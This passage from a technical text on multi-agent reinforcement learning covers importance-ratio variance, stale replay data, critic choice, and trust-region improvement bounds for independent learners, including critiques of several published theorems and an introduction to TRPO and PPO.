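Even agents that know every ratio may not want to use them all. A ratio averages to 1 over data from the old policy, so its variance is its second moment minus 1. For one agent, the second moment is

E[ratio²] = Σ π_new(a)²/π_old(a)

which in the example is 0.04/0.1 + 0.64/0.9 ≈ 1.11. Agents draw their actions independently, so the expectation of the product of their squared ratios is the product of the expectations:

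E[joint ratio²] = E[ratio₁²] × … × E[ratioₙ²]

If every agent raises its probability of an action from 0.1 to 0.2, the second moment of the joint importance weight is about 1.23 for two agents, 2.9 for ten and 17 for 27. A common rule of thumb divides the number of samples by this second moment to estimate the equivalent number of equally weighted samples. By that rule, 1,000 stored rounds are equivalent to 810 with two agents, 349 with ten and 58 with 27, even though each agent's policy has changed only modestly.

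*Off-Policy Multi-Agent Decomposed Policy Gradients* (2020) cites this exponential growth as a major obstacle to using off-policy data with stochastic multi-agent policies. Averaging over all possible joint actions is an alternative to reweighting the stored ones, but the number of possible joint actions also grows exponentially with the number of agents.

Zhao and Li (2026), in *Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio*, recommend that each agent use only its own ratio. They compare two ways to account for other agents: adding their rewards to an agent's advantage, or multiplying their ratios into its weight. They prove that both can give the same expected gradient on a fresh batch, when every ratio is 1. Once the policies have changed, multiplying in the other agents' ratios adds variance. In a one-step game with 20 agents, Zhao and Li measured up to nine times as much variance with this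 method.

However, the proof of equal gradients applies only to the fresh batch. Once the agents' policies have changed, the other agents' ratios contain information found nowhere else in the stored data, such as the difference between 0.5 and 0.6 in the table. Leaving these ratios out is often sensible, but it adds bias in exchange for lower variance.

In *Generalized Per-Agent Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Optimization*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) truncate the importance-sampling ratios twice. This keeps the correction sensitive to changes in an agent's own policy without letting other agents' changes make it arbitrarily large. They report that this is more stable than truncating only the agent's own ratio. Their agents train with global information, so fully independent learners cannot use the method.

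### The stored states come from the old joint policy

Weighting the actions in a state does not change how often that state appears in the batch. Suppose an episode ends as soon as both agents play 1. If each agent plays 1 with probability 0.1, 82% of episodes survive 20 rounds. This falls to 67% if only agent 1 raises its probability to 0.2, and to 44% if both agents do. After both change, a critic or actor trained on the old batch therefore gives late states almost twice the weight they should have.

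In principle, the remedy is a second weight, the density ratio, which is a state's new frequency divided by its old one. Zhang and colleagues note that practitioners usually leave it out. Without it, the update is no longer gradient ascent on the return, but it has worked well in large experiments. They also prove that an actor-critic algorithm can reach the optimal policy without this correction. The proof covers one agent in a finite MDP with fixed transition probabilities and a separate policy parameter for every state and action.

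Independent learners violate that last condition. Luo, Jiang and Lu (2023) point out in *Model-Based Decentralized Policy Optimization* that the standard argument for steady improvement replaces the new policy's state frequencies with the old policy's. This is a reasonable approximation when one policy changes slightly, but small changes by many agents can add up to a large change in the joint policy. Their bound on the shift in what an agent observes has one term for the change in its own policy and another for changes in everything hidden from it, including the other agents' policies.

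Luo and colleagues respond by training each agent partly on data from a learned model of its environment. The hidden part of the model changes more slowly than that of the real environment, so the generated data are more stable. But this stability comes from averaging over past behaviour, which makes the model lag in the same way as the critic. Luo and colleagues therefore add a component that predicts the next change from previous ones. The method outperformed its model-free counterpart on several cooperative tasks, including simulated football.

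Correcting exactly for the states would require multiplying the joint ratios of all earlier steps in the episode. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the variance of such a product grows exponentially with the number of steps if the log ratios are independent and normally distributed. With several agents, the product includes a ratio for every agent at every step. If two agents each raise the probability of one of their two actions from 0.1 to 0.2, the product's second moment over 20 rounds is about 68, so 1,000 episodes have an effective sample size of about 15.

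### How reuse makes the data older

The first gradient step on a fresh batch has none of these sampling problems, because every ratio is 1 and the states come from the current joint policy. Apart from noise and critic error, each agent's gradient is correct when it is computed, although the agents' steps may still combine badly. From the second step onwards, the data are stale.

PPO usually makes several passes, called epochs, over each batch. Lee and colleagues used ten in their 2021 comparison of independent algorithms. Independent learners run their epochs at the same time, so every agent's policy has changed by the last pass. If each pass raises p₂ by 0.01, then p₂ is 0.09 higher when the tenth pass begins, and agent 1's estimated preference for action 1 is 0.45 too high. Recomputing agent 1's own ratio after each pass does not remove this error. Even for a single agent, Su and colleagues'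 bound has a separate term for drift within a batch, and it grows with episode length.

Asynchronous collection adds a delay. To avoid waiting, many systems gather data with copies of the policies while training continues. If the data arrive k updates late, the critic moves towards a value that is already k updates old, and its lag becomes

e = d/β + kd

In the running example, a delay of five updates raises the lag from 0.3 to 0.45. Su and colleagues extend their guarantee to asynchronous training, but this requires an additional, delay-dependent limit on the critic's step size. If the step size exceeds that limit, the guarantee no longer applies, though learning may still converge.

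Replay buffers can add far more error. Suppose p₂ has risen from 0.1 to 0.5 in steps of 0.01 and agent 1's buffer holds equal amounts of data from each step. Both action values are linear in p₂, so sampling the buffer uniformly has the same effect as facing an agent with p₂ = 0.3. Action 1 appears to be worth 1.1 and action 0 appears to be worth 0.6, but against the current agent 2 they are worth 0.5 and 1.0. Training longer on this buffer strengthens agent 1's preference for action 1, even though action 0 is now better.

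An agent can detect some outdated data from its own ratios. *GIPO* (2026) examined the replay of old data in a simulation of a robot arm opening a door. PPO's clipping, which stops a sample from influencing the policy once its ratio has moved too far from 1, left more old samples with almost no effect than smoother weighting did. This wastes data, but it also removes samples collected under a very different policy. With several agents, however, clipping can miss outdated samples. If agent 2's policy has changed and agent 1's has not, agent 1's ratios are all close to 1 and the outdated samples count in full.

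An age limit on the records does not depend on the ratios. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026), which covers training single language models, uses a maximum age of ten training steps. A limit of one step left almost nothing to reuse, while much older data led to more clipping and worse performance. Still, an age limit alone did not fully control the policy lag at scale. For independent learners, the right limit would also depend on how fast the other agents are changing.

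### Experience replay among independent learners

Replay was an early obstacle for deep multi-agent learning. Deep Q-learning relies on large replay buffers for stability and efficiency, but several multi-agent projects had shortened them or stopped using them. *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues, 2017) tested two ways of keeping the buffer.

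The experiments used combat scenarios from the video game StarCraft, with three marines against three or five against five. A separate agent controlled each marine on one side and observed only the part of the map around it, while the game's built-in AI controlled the other side. The agents learned by independent Q-learning over 2,500 episodes. Their exploration rate, the chance of taking a random action, fell from 1 to 0.02 during the first 1,500. Each method was tested with a recurrent network, which remembers earlier observations, and with a feed-forward network, which doesn't.

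One remedy was to store the probabilities with which the other agents had chosen their actions. When an agent later sampled a record, it weighted the error by the product of the other agents' ratios of current to stored probability. An independent actor leaves this product out. Q-learning is off-policy, so it needs no ratio for the agent's own action.

The weights varied so much that Foerster and colleagues clipped them to between 0.01 and 2, took the (n − 1)th root for n agents, and divided by a running average. With five agents, clipping and then taking the root leaves weights between about 0.32 and 1.19, which greatly weakens the correction. The correction is also only approximate when agents have local views, because the other agents' histories depend on their policies too.

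The other remedy was a fingerprint, a set of extra inputs that indicate when a record was made. Foerster and colleagues used the training iteration and the exploration rate. In the two-agent game, a critic with the iteration as an input could learn that action 1 was worth 1.7 early in training and 1.4 later, instead of averaging the two. Unlike the weights, a fingerprint doesn't require the other agents' action probabilities.

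Plain replay did better than no replay in every case, despite the stale data. Without a buffer, the agents overfitted to their current behaviour, and when they explored, they reached situations whose value estimates they had not updated for many iterations. With feed-forward networks, the weights brought a slight improvement over plain replay and the fingerprint brought a large one. Combining the two brought no further benefit.

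The weights became less useful as exploration declined, because most of them were then about the exploration rate or smaller, and only a few records had much influence on learning. With recurrent networks, both remedies helped less, and neither helped in the three-marine scenario. The recurrent networks could already infer the stage of training from observations such as teammates' seemingly random moves. A linear model could predict the exploration rate fairly well from their internal state.

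These experiments used Q-learning, and Foerster and colleagues left actor-critic methods to future work. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents fingerprints as a way to reduce the problem. Later results also confirm that old data do not always ruin learning. Lee and colleagues trained independent Q-learners on Pong for 1.2 million steps with a buffer of one million transitions, and these agents came second among all the algorithms tested. However, the agents shared parameters, and a Pong player may not need to adapt much to the opponent. On a task that required communication, the same method did poorly until it had a recurrent network.

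Other researchers changed what the buffer contains or how agents learn from it:

- *MA2QL* (2022) has agents take turns to learn. Its theory holds strictly only if the buffer contains nothing from before the current turn, when the other agents behaved differently.
- *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space* (2023) stores old policies instead of old transitions and runs them again to collect a new dataset. This gives each agent a stationary environment to learn from, at the cost of fresh interaction.
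- *Best Possible Q-Learning* (2023) makes use of the variety in old data. Each agent looks for the most favourable transition probabilities in its buffers, so it learns what an action is worth if its teammates respond as well as possible. The changing data are then "no longer a drawback" but a necessary condition.

The last method's optimistic values don't solve every coordination problem. In the two-agent game, both actions would be worth 2, because each belongs to one of the two best joint actions. The agents would still have to choose the same joint action.

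The effect of data age also varies between tasks in recent work on teams of language models. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026) found that older data lowered performance on two tasks and made little difference on a third. On a fourth task, the pattern reversed for one of the two methods tested.

### Centralized or decentralized critic: bias against variance

A centralized critic that takes all agents' actions as input can avoid part of the lag, but it can make actor updates noisier. Lyu and colleagues prove that, once converged, centralized and decentralized critics give the same expected gradient, and that the gradient's variance is at least as large with the centralized critic.

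Critic convergence is a strong assumption while policies are changing, and moving targets tend to make a decentralized critic more biased. Still, in the 2021 experiments by Lyu and colleagues, mostly with 20 runs per method, centralized and decentralized critics performed about equally well on most tasks, including StarCraft combat. Where results differed, the decentralized critic was usually more reliable. When agents had to catch a moving target together, enlarging the grid from 4 × 4 to 12 × 12 hurt the centralized critic more. This fits the theory, because agents have more possible observations to average over on a larger grid.

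When a critic takes in only the global state, as in the tiger example, its bias is separate from the lag. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) prove in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that this bias can remain even when the critic's values are exact, so fresh data would not remove it.

Which critic is more accurate depends on how fast the other agents change. Suppose that each update in the one-shot game uses 100 samples of action 1 at p₂ = 0.1. A centralized critic that outputs the fixed rewards of 2 and −1 has no lag, but averaging them over 100 samples leaves noise with a standard deviation of 0.09. A decentralized critic with β = 0.1 has noise of about 0.02, plus a lag of 0.3 if p₂ has been drifting by 0.01 per update. If p₂ drifts a tenth as fast, the lag falls to 0.03 and the decentralized critic becomes more accurate.

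## Why limiting each policy change bounds the damage

A policy gradient predicts the effect of a very small policy change. In practice, each actor takes a larger step using data from its old policy, while the other agents update their policies too. The predicted gain becomes less reliable as the policies change more, so limiting each change limits the error.

### The bound for one agent

Write J(π) for the expected return of policy π. When a lone agent replaces its old policy with a new one, the gain is exactly

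J(new) − J(old) = 1/(1 − γ) × average of A(s, a)

where A is the old policy's advantage. The average runs over actions from the new policy and over states as often as the new policy visits them, with later visits discounted. To see why, follow the new policy and add up the discounted values of r + γV(s′) − V(s), where V is the old policy's value. All the V terms cancel except the first, which leaves the new return minus the old one.

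The agent cannot compute this average before it updates, because its data contain the states that the old policy visited. It therefore uses a surrogate, which keeps the old state frequencies and changes only the actions. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved how wrong the surrogate can be. Let α be the largest TV between the old and new policies in any state, and M the largest absolute advantage. Then

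J(new) − J(old) ≥ surrogate gain − 4γM/(1 − γ)² × α²

Their first proof runs the two policies side by side with the same random numbers, so that in any shared state they pick different actions with probability at most α. In outline:

1. The old policy's advantages average to zero, so the new policy's expected advantage in a state comes entirely from disagreements. These have probability at most α, and each replaces one advantage with another, a difference of at most 2M. The expected advantage is therefore at most 2αM in size.
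2. Before the first disagreement, both runs visit the same states and the surrogate makes no error. The probability that they have disagreed before step t is at most tα.
3. After a disagreement, the runs may be in different states. Their expected advantages then differ by at most 4αM, so the error at step t is at most tα × 4αM.
4. The discounted sum γ + 2γ² + 3γ³ + … equals γ/(1 − γ)², which gives the penalty in the bound.

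The change α thus enters twice. The first disagreement takes the agent to a state that the old policy would not have reached, and the second gives it a different advantage there. The surrogate already accounts for the first disagreement. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects how many future steps count, and the other reflects how long an early disagreement can keep affecting them.

The bound is useful because the penalty is proportional to α², so it shrinks faster than the maximum surrogate gain as α decreases. With M = 1 and γ = 0.9, the surrogate gain is at most 20α and the penalty is 360α². At α = 0.1, the gain can reach 2, but the penalty is 3.6. At α = 0.01, the gain can reach 0.2, and the penalty is only 0.036. In this example, the bound can guarantee an improvement only if α is below about 0.056.

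A penalty proportional to α would not work. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Counteracts Delayed CSI in Multi-Satellite Systems* (2026), a paper on training satellites to coordinate their transmissions, derives such a penalty, 2γMα/(1 − γ)². It then rejects this penalty as valid but "insufficient for guaranteeing policy improvement" and uses the squared version instead. In the example, the unsquared penalty equals 180α, which is nine times the largest possible gain at every step size.

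Schulman and colleagues restate the bound in terms of KL using the inequality TV² ≤ KL. Pinsker's inequality, TV² ≤ KL/2, is twice as tight and reduces the penalty to 2γM/(1 − γ)² times the largest KL in any state.

### Treating the team as one agent

The same theorem covers a team with a shared reward if we treat the joint policy as that of a single controller, which faces an ordinary MDP. If each of N agents stays within a KL limit δ in every state, the joint KL is at most Nδ and the squared joint TV is at most Nδ/2. This gives

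J(new) − J(old) ≥ joint surrogate gain − 2γMNδ/(1 − γ)²

Estimating the joint surrogate from stored data requires the joint ratio, but an independent learner has access only to its own ratio. Sun and colleagues point out that the single-agent guarantee therefore does not carry over directly to independent PPO or MAPPO, which both use each agent's own ratio.

The two-agent game isolates this difficulty because it has only one state. An update therefore cannot change how often the agents visit each state, and the joint surrogate is exact at any step size. When both agents switch fully to action 1, the expected reward falls from 0.35 to −1. This entire loss comes from the difference between the joint surrogate and what the agents calculate separately.

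### From separate surrogates to the joint one

Agent i's own advantage, Aᵢ(s, aᵢ), is the joint advantage averaged over the other agents' old policies. A decentralized critic gives this advantage once it has converged under the old joint policy. Agent i's separate surrogate gain, Lᵢ, is 1/(1 − γ) times the average product of its own ratio and advantage.

Consider two agents in some state, and write cᵢ(aᵢ) for the change in the probability that agent i picks aᵢ. The new joint policy is a product, which expands to

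(π₁ + c₁)(π₂ + c₂) = π₁π₂ + c₁π₂ + π₁c₂ + c₁c₂

where π₁ and π₂ are the old policies. Now multiply each term by the joint advantage A(s, a₁, a₂) and sum over both actions:

- π₁π₂ gives zero, because the old joint policy's advantages average to zero.
- c₁π₂ averages the advantage over agent 2's old policy, which leaves Σ c₁(a₁)A₁(s, a₁). This is agent 1's separate surrogate gain in this state.
- π₁c₂ gives agent 2's separate surrogate gain in the same way.
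- c₁c₂ gives the interaction term, the part of the gain that exists only because both agents moved.

The absolute values of cᵢ sum to 2TVᵢ by the definition of TV. No advantage exceeds M in absolute value, so the interaction term is at most 4M × TV₁ × TV₂.

With more agents, the expansion also contains products of three or more changes, but a sum over pairs still bounds the total. Suppose the agents switch to their new policies one at a time. The gain from agent i's switch differs from its separate surrogate gain only because the agents before it have already switched. Undo those earlier switches one by one. Each reversal changes the gain by a sum that contains cᵢ, one earlier agent's cⱼ and ordinary probabilities for everyone else, so it contributes at most 4M × TVᵢ × TVⱼ. Each pair of agents appears once. In any state, then,

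|joint surrogate gain − sum of separate gains| ≤ 4M × (sum over pairs of TVᵢ × TVⱼ)

before the factor of 1/(1 − γ) that applies to both sides.

*Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (Le and Ta, 2026) studies methods that avoid the difference by measuring each agent's gain after the earlier agents have switched to their new policies. Those gains add up exactly, but agents need each other's ratios to estimate the gains.

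With a KL limit, Pinsker's inequality keeps each TV below √(δ/2), so each product of two TVs is at most δ/2. There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and the interaction terms are at most

4M × N(N − 1)/2 × δ/2 = M N(N − 1) δ

As δ shrinks, the separate gains fall more slowly than the bound on the interaction terms. For small δ, the best update available to agent i raises its expected advantage in a state by about σᵢ√(2δ), where σᵢ is the standard deviation of its own advantages under the old policy. If δ falls by a factor of 100, the separate gains fall by a factor of only 10, while the bound on the interaction terms falls by a factor of 100.

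Adding the cost of the changed state frequencies gives a guarantee for independent actors:

J(new) − J(old) ≥ L₁ + … + L_N − M N(N − 1) δ/(1 − γ) − 2γMNδ/(1 − γ)²

Both penalties are proportional to δ. If at least one agent can make a separate gain in some state the team visits, then for a small enough δ the team improves when every agent takes its best step within the limit, even though they all step at once without knowing what the others are doing.

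The guarantee requires that the advantages be exact, that the agents observe the full state, and that the KL limit hold in every state. *MA-FPPO* (2026) derives a related bound for a joint policy under similar conditions. If agents act on histories, the limit must also hold uniformly over histories. An agent whose critic lags, as the critics in the previous section did, maximizes the wrong separate surrogate, and no KL limit corrects this error.

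### Step sizes in the two-agent game

At p₁ = p₂ = 0.1, action 1 is worth 1.5 more than action 0 to each agent. An agent that raises its probability of playing 1 by Δ therefore expects a gain of 1.5Δ. If both do so, the expected reward is

4(0.1 + Δ) − 5(0.1 + Δ)² = 0.35 + 3Δ − 5Δ²

The 3Δ is the sum of the two separate gains, and −5Δ² is the interaction term. The coefficient −5 is the reward for (1, 1) minus the rewards for (1, 0) and (0, 1) plus the reward for (0, 0), or −1 − 2 − 2 + 0. Each agent's update assumes that the other agent will keep playing mostly 0, so it includes the benefit of being the only one to play 1 but not the loss when both play 1.

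| Both agents move from 0.1 to | KL per agent | Sum of separate gains | Interaction term | New expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.037 | 0.30 | −0.05 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 0.23 | 0.90 | −0.45 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.79 | 1.80 | −1.80 | 0.35 |
| 1 | infinite | 2.70 | −4.05 | −1 |

When the agents each step to 0.2, the team gains 0.25 of the predicted 0.30. A step to 0.4 gives the largest gain of any equal step, although it is only half of the predicted gain. At 0.7 the interaction term cancels the whole predicted gain, and beyond that the team loses. Any finite KL limit rules out the full switch, but only a limit below about 0.79 guarantees that an equal step upwards from this starting point leaves the team better off.

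The general bound is reasonably close here. The joint advantages are the rewards minus 0.35, and their largest absolute value is M = 1.65. The bound therefore limits the interaction term to 4M × Δ² = 6.6Δ², compared with its actual size of 5Δ². This guarantees an improvement for steps up to about 0.45, while the true limit is 0.6.

Interaction terms can also be positive. If agent 1 raised p₁ to 0.2 while agent 2 lowered p₂ to 0, their separate gains would cancel, but the interaction term would add 0.05 and raise the expected reward to 0.40. Independent learners cannot optimize for this benefit because it does not appear in either agent's advantages. Similarly, at p₁ = p₂ = 0.4 neither agent can gain by changing its policy alone, so no further improvement is guaranteed, although the best joint actions earn 2.

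### Sun and colleagues' bound

Two published theorems aim to give independent actors the same kind of guarantee. In the one by Sun and colleagues, agents share a reward and each acts on its own local state. The theorem assumes that M bounds every advantage that appears in the proof, including advantages computed when only some of the agents have updated. Let T be the sum over agents of the average TV between each agent's old and new policies. For any agent k, the theorem states that

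J(new) − J(old) ≥ 1/(1 − γ) × [U₁ + … + U_N − 2NγMT/(1 − γ)]

where J is the expected return as agent k's own value function measures it, and Uⱼ is a surrogate for agent j's update, evaluated on agent k's data.

The proof starts by writing agent k's gain exactly as the shift in its transition probabilities, multiplied by the old values and averaged over the new state frequencies. It splits the shift into one part per agent by switching the agents one at a time, as in the earlier decomposition, and turns each part into a surrogate Uⱼ. Then it replaces the new state frequencies with the old ones. For each agent j, the resulting error is at most the change in state frequencies, which is at most 2γT/(1 − γ), times the largest expected advantage of its policy change, which the proof bounds by M.

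We can test the theorem by asking how large the surrogates could possibly be. By the same reasoning as for a single agent, Uⱼ is at most 2M times agent j's average TV, so all of them together are at most 2MT. The bound can be positive only if this exceeds the penalty:

2MT > 2NγMT/(1 − γ)

M and T cancel, which leaves 1 − γ > Nγ, or

γ < 1/(N + 1)

For the gain to exceed the penalty, γ would have to be below 1/3 with two agents and below about 0.036 with 27, but reinforcement learning usually uses values close to 1. At γ = 0.99 with two agents, the penalty is at least 198 times the largest conceivable gain. Smaller steps do not help because T cancels out of the comparison, so the lower bound is highest when the policies do not change.

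The split into surrogates is also flawed, because the surrogate Uⱼ applies agent j's old and new policies to agent k's local state and action, while the effect of agent j's update on agent k's environment depends on agent j's own action. In the two-agent game with a penalty state, where both agents move from 0.1 to 0.2, the formula gives agent 2's contribution to the shift as 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, but the correct figure is 0.02, as calculated earlier. So even setting aside the size of the penalty, the proof does not establish the theorem in general.

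### Decentralized policy optimization

Su and Lu (2022), in *Decentralized Policy Optimization*, proposed a method of that name (DPO) for agents that share neither parameters nor information. Their Theorem 1 assumes that every agent observes the state. Write KLᵢ for the largest KL between agent i's old and new policies in any state. The theorem states that

J(new) − J(old) ≥ (1/N) ΣLᵢ − 2M/(1 − γ) × Σ√KLᵢ − 4γM/(1 − γ)² × ΣKLᵢ

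where each sum runs over the agents. Every term involves only one agent, so each agent can maximize its own part without communicating. That is exactly the form that independent learning needs.

The proof starts from the single-agent bound for the joint policy, which supplies the last term. The joint surrogate differs from agent i's separate surrogate by at most 2M/(1 − γ) times the TV between the other agents' old and new joint policies. An inequality between TV and KL replaces the TV with a term in the square root of the KL. Averaging over the N choices of i gives the factor 1/N, and a final inequality splits the square root into one term per agent.

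Unlike the proof by Sun and colleagues, this one holds up. The trouble lies in the sizes of the terms. Agent i's surrogate gain Lᵢ is at most 2M/(1 − γ) times its TV, which Pinsker's inequality caps at √(KLᵢ/2). Its share of the gain in the bound therefore satisfies

Lᵢ/N ≤ 2M/(1 − γ) × √KLᵢ/(N√2)

The middle term of the theorem subtracts 2M/(1 − γ) × √KLᵢ for the same agent, which is at least N√2 times the largest possible gain. That factor is about 2.8 for two agents and 38 for 27 agents, and the last term adds to the penalty. These ratios hold for every discount factor, game and step size.

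If each agent maximizes its part of the bound with the stated constants, it keeps its old policy. The joint policy then "improves monotonically" only in the sense that its return never falls, and it converges because it never changes. In the two-agent game, when both agents step from 0.1 to 0.2, the return rises by 0.25, but the theorem guarantees only a change of at least 0.15 − 1.26 = −1.11.

Su and Lu acknowledge part of this. They write that the constants are large, so optimizing the objective directly would make the steps small. With exact updates, the steps would be zero. Their working algorithm replaces the constants with two coefficients that adapt during training, and it replaces the largest KL with an average. They acknowledge that the guarantee may no longer hold after these changes. Jiang and colleagues, whose survey shares two authors with the DPO paper, still describe the theoretical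 iteration as improving monotonically and do not mention that it leaves the policies unchanged.

The survey also covers TVPO, a 2024 follow-up by Su and Lu that penalizes TV with a coefficient ω. In the two-agent game, an agent's TVPO objective rises by 1.5Δ − ωΔ when the agent raises its probability of playing 1 by Δ. Both terms are linear in Δ, so the best step is either a full switch or no change. Both agents switch fully if ω is below 1.5, which drops the reward to −1, and neither moves if ω is above 1.5. Jiang and colleagues report that a large ω may make the steps small, as with DPO, and give the same remedy, an adaptive coefficient.

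### What a small trust region still guarantees

In practice, Sun and colleagues use a hard constraint instead of maximizing their lower bound. The constraint is a trust region, the set of new policies close enough to the old one for the algorithm to accept. They interpret the theorem to mean that a small trust region rules out a collapse in performance, which is correct but a weaker claim than steady improvement.

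In fact, it follows directly from the exact expression for the gain. The new joint policy's expected advantage is at least −2αM in every state, where α is now the largest joint TV, so the return cannot fall by more than 2αM/(1 − γ). With a KL limit δ on each agent in every state, this becomes

largest possible loss = M√(2Nδ)/(1 − γ)

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, and M = 1. The return then lies between 0 and 100. With two agents and δ = 0.01, the simple argument shows that one update can lower the return by at most 20. Sun and colleagues' theorem gives a cap of about 5,600, even if all the surrogates are non-negative, which is no restriction because the return cannot fall by more than 100. The simple argument gives a smaller cap than their formula whenever Nγ exceeds 1 − γ, which is the same range in which their lower bound cannot be positive.

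This cap holds no matter how badly the agents' critics estimate advantages, because it depends only on how far the policies moved. But it applies to each update separately, so many small losses can still add up to a large one.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) proves a similar cap for limits on the average KL over states. If a single agent's update does not lower the surrogate and the average KL is at most δ, the return falls by at most √(2δ) × γε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's expected advantage. For a team, Nδ replaces δ, provided that the joint surrogate does not fall. Because ε is a maximum over states, a drastic policy change in a rarely visited state can make the cap much larger.

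### Where the first-order penalties come from

When the gain and the penalty are both proportional to the size of the step, their ratio is the same for every step. If the penalty is larger than the gain at one step size, it is larger at every step size. If the penalty is instead proportional to the square of the step size, halving the step halves the gain but quarters the penalty, so the gain is always larger when the step is small enough.

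Each proof loses the second factor of the policy change at an identifiable point. Sun and colleagues' error is a product of the change in state frequencies and the expected advantage of a policy change. Both factors shrink with the step, but the proof replaces the second with the constant M. Achiam and colleagues' bound has a penalty that also looks first order,

2γε/(1 − γ)² × average TV

but ε is itself at most 2αM. Substituting that gives a squared penalty again, as Achiam and colleagues point out. *MA-FPPO* likewise keeps the factor, bounding the expected advantage by twice the largest advantage times the TV. Making the same change in Sun and colleagues' proof would give a squared penalty, though it would not repair the surrogates Uⱼ.

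The loss in DPO's proof comes from comparing the joint surrogate with one agent's surrogate at a time. The joint surrogate contains every agent's separate gain, so subtracting agent i's gain leaves the other agents' gains, which are first order, in the remainder. The proof counts this remainder as a possible loss, even though most of it may be benefit. In the two-agent game with steps of 0.1, the joint gain is 0.25 and agent 1's separate gain is 0.15. The remaining 0.10 is agent 2's gain of 0.15 plus the interaction term of −0.05. Comparing the joint surrogate with the sum of the separate surrogates leaves only the interaction term.

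Wu, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Coordinated Proximal Policy Optimization*, have a similar problem even though their agents coordinate during training and use joint ratios. Their bound on the error of the joint surrogate is

4γM/(1 − γ) × [1 − (1 − α₁) × … × (1 − α_N)]

where αᵢ measures agent i's largest policy change. For small changes, the bracket is roughly the sum of the αᵢ. Wu and colleagues correctly conclude that the error bound grows with each agent's change and with the number of agents. But if αᵢ is at least agent i's largest TV, the penalty exceeds any possible joint surrogate gain when γ is above 1/2. The squared bound of Schulman and colleagues, applied to the joint policy, does not have this problem.

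### A penalty that each agent can apply alone

The interaction bound also yields an objective of the kind that Su and Lu wanted. Twice the product of two numbers is at most the sum of their squares, so the sum over pairs of TVᵢ × TVⱼ is at most (N − 1)/2 times the sum of the squared TVs. Pinsker's inequality turns each squared TV into KLᵢ/2. The result is

J(new) − J(old) ≥ Σ (Lᵢ − K × KLᵢ), with K = M(N − 1)/(1 − γ) + 2γM/(1 − γ)²

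Each term again involves only one agent. The agents need to know N and a bound on M in advance, but they need not exchange anything during training. There is no square root or factor of 1/N, and leaving the policy unchanged is no longer the best update.

In the one-shot game, where γ = 0, K equals 1.65. Each agent therefore maximizes 1.5Δ − 1.65 × KL. Setting the derivative to zero gives a new probability of about 0.285, at a KL of 0.10. If both agents make this update, the bound guarantees a gain of 0.22 and the true gain is 0.38, raising the expected reward from 0.35 to 0.73.

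A team that trains together could estimate the interaction terms instead of bounding them. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) does something similar for one agent's decisions over time. It trains an orchestrator, which repeatedly decides how to use a group of worker agents, and keeps the workers fixed while the orchestrator updates. If the surrogate includes only the first-order effects of the orchestrator's new decisions, its error is second order in the orchestrator's policy change. Adding the effects of pairs of decisions reduces the error to third order. When a measure β of the cumulative change is 0.1, the bound on the remaining error falls from about 0.0052 to 0.00017 times the largest total reward. Independent learners cannot estimate such terms between agents, because a pair term requires both agents' policy changes.

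The weakness of the squared bounds is that they cover the worst case. Suppose that all agents' own advantages have the same standard deviation σ in every state. For small steps, the guarantee for independent actors is then positive if

δ < 2σ²/(M²[N − 1 + 2γ/(1 − γ)]²)

In the bracket, the N − 1 term comes from interactions between agents, and the 2γ/(1 − γ) term comes from the changed state frequencies. At γ = 0.99 the second term is 198, so it is larger than the first until there are about 200 agents. With two agents and σ equal to a tenth of M, δ would have to be below about 5 × 10⁻⁷. Su and Lu's experiments used KL targets between 0.001 and 0.1, which are at least 2,000 times as large as that limit. The theory shows that a safe step size exists and why it shrinks as agents are added, but useful values of δ have come from experiments.

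## Enforcing the limit: constraints, penalties, clipping and early stopping

An independent agent can limit its own policy change without any information from the others. It needs only its advantages, its current action probabilities, and its action probabilities from when it collected the batch. Several methods use these quantities, but each can still let the policy move further than intended, for reasons that differ by method.

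### TRPO: a constraint on the average KL

Schulman and colleagues turned their bound into an algorithm, trust region policy optimization (TRPO). The agent maximizes its surrogate objective while keeping KL(old, new), averaged over the states in the batch, at or below δ. They chose a constraint over a penalty because the penalty coefficient from the theory makes the steps tiny, and a better one is hard to choose by hand. In their 2015 experiments, simulated hopping and walking robots failed to move forward when trained with a fixed coefficient, even at its best setting. TRPO succeeded on every task with δ = 0.01.

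Write Δθ for the change in the policy's parameters. One update goes as follows:

1. The agent computes the gradient g of the surrogate at the old policy and treats the surrogate as linear, so the expected gain is g·Δθ.
2. It treats the KL as quadratic. The KL and its slope are both zero at the old policy, so the leading term is ½ΔθᵀFΔθ. The matrix F, known as the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly the action probabilities respond to each parameter.
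3. It solves this simplified problem. The answer is Δθ = √(2δ/(gᵀF⁻¹g)) × F⁻¹g. The direction F⁻¹g is the natural gradient, and the square root sets the length so that the quadratic KL equals δ. For a large network, the agent finds F⁻¹g with the conjugate gradient method, which never has to store or invert F.
4. It runs a line search, shrinking the step until the actual KL is within δ and the surrogate has improved.

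The last step matters because the first three rely on approximations. In the two-agent game with p₁ = p₂ = 0.1, let agent 1's only parameter be the log-odds of playing 1, ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)). Then F is 0.09 and g is 1.5 × 0.09 = 0.135. With δ = 0.01, the formula raises the log-odds by 0.47, which moves p₁ to 0.151. The actual KL is 0.0113, slightly over the limit. Halving the increase in log-odds gives p₁ = 0.123 and a KL of 0.0027.

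The size of g cancels out of the formula in step 3, so agent 1 takes the same step whether it prefers action 1 by 0.05 or by 1.5. This is a problem for independent learners. Near p₂ = 0.4, agent 1 has almost no real preference, so noise or a lagging critic determines the direction, and the agent still moves about as far as the limit allows. The line search does not catch this because it checks the surrogate on the same data.

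### A KL penalty with an adjustable coefficient

A simpler approach is to subtract the KL from the objective and take ordinary gradient steps. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), the paper that introduced PPO, includes a version in which the agent maximizes the average of

ratio × A − β KL(old, new)

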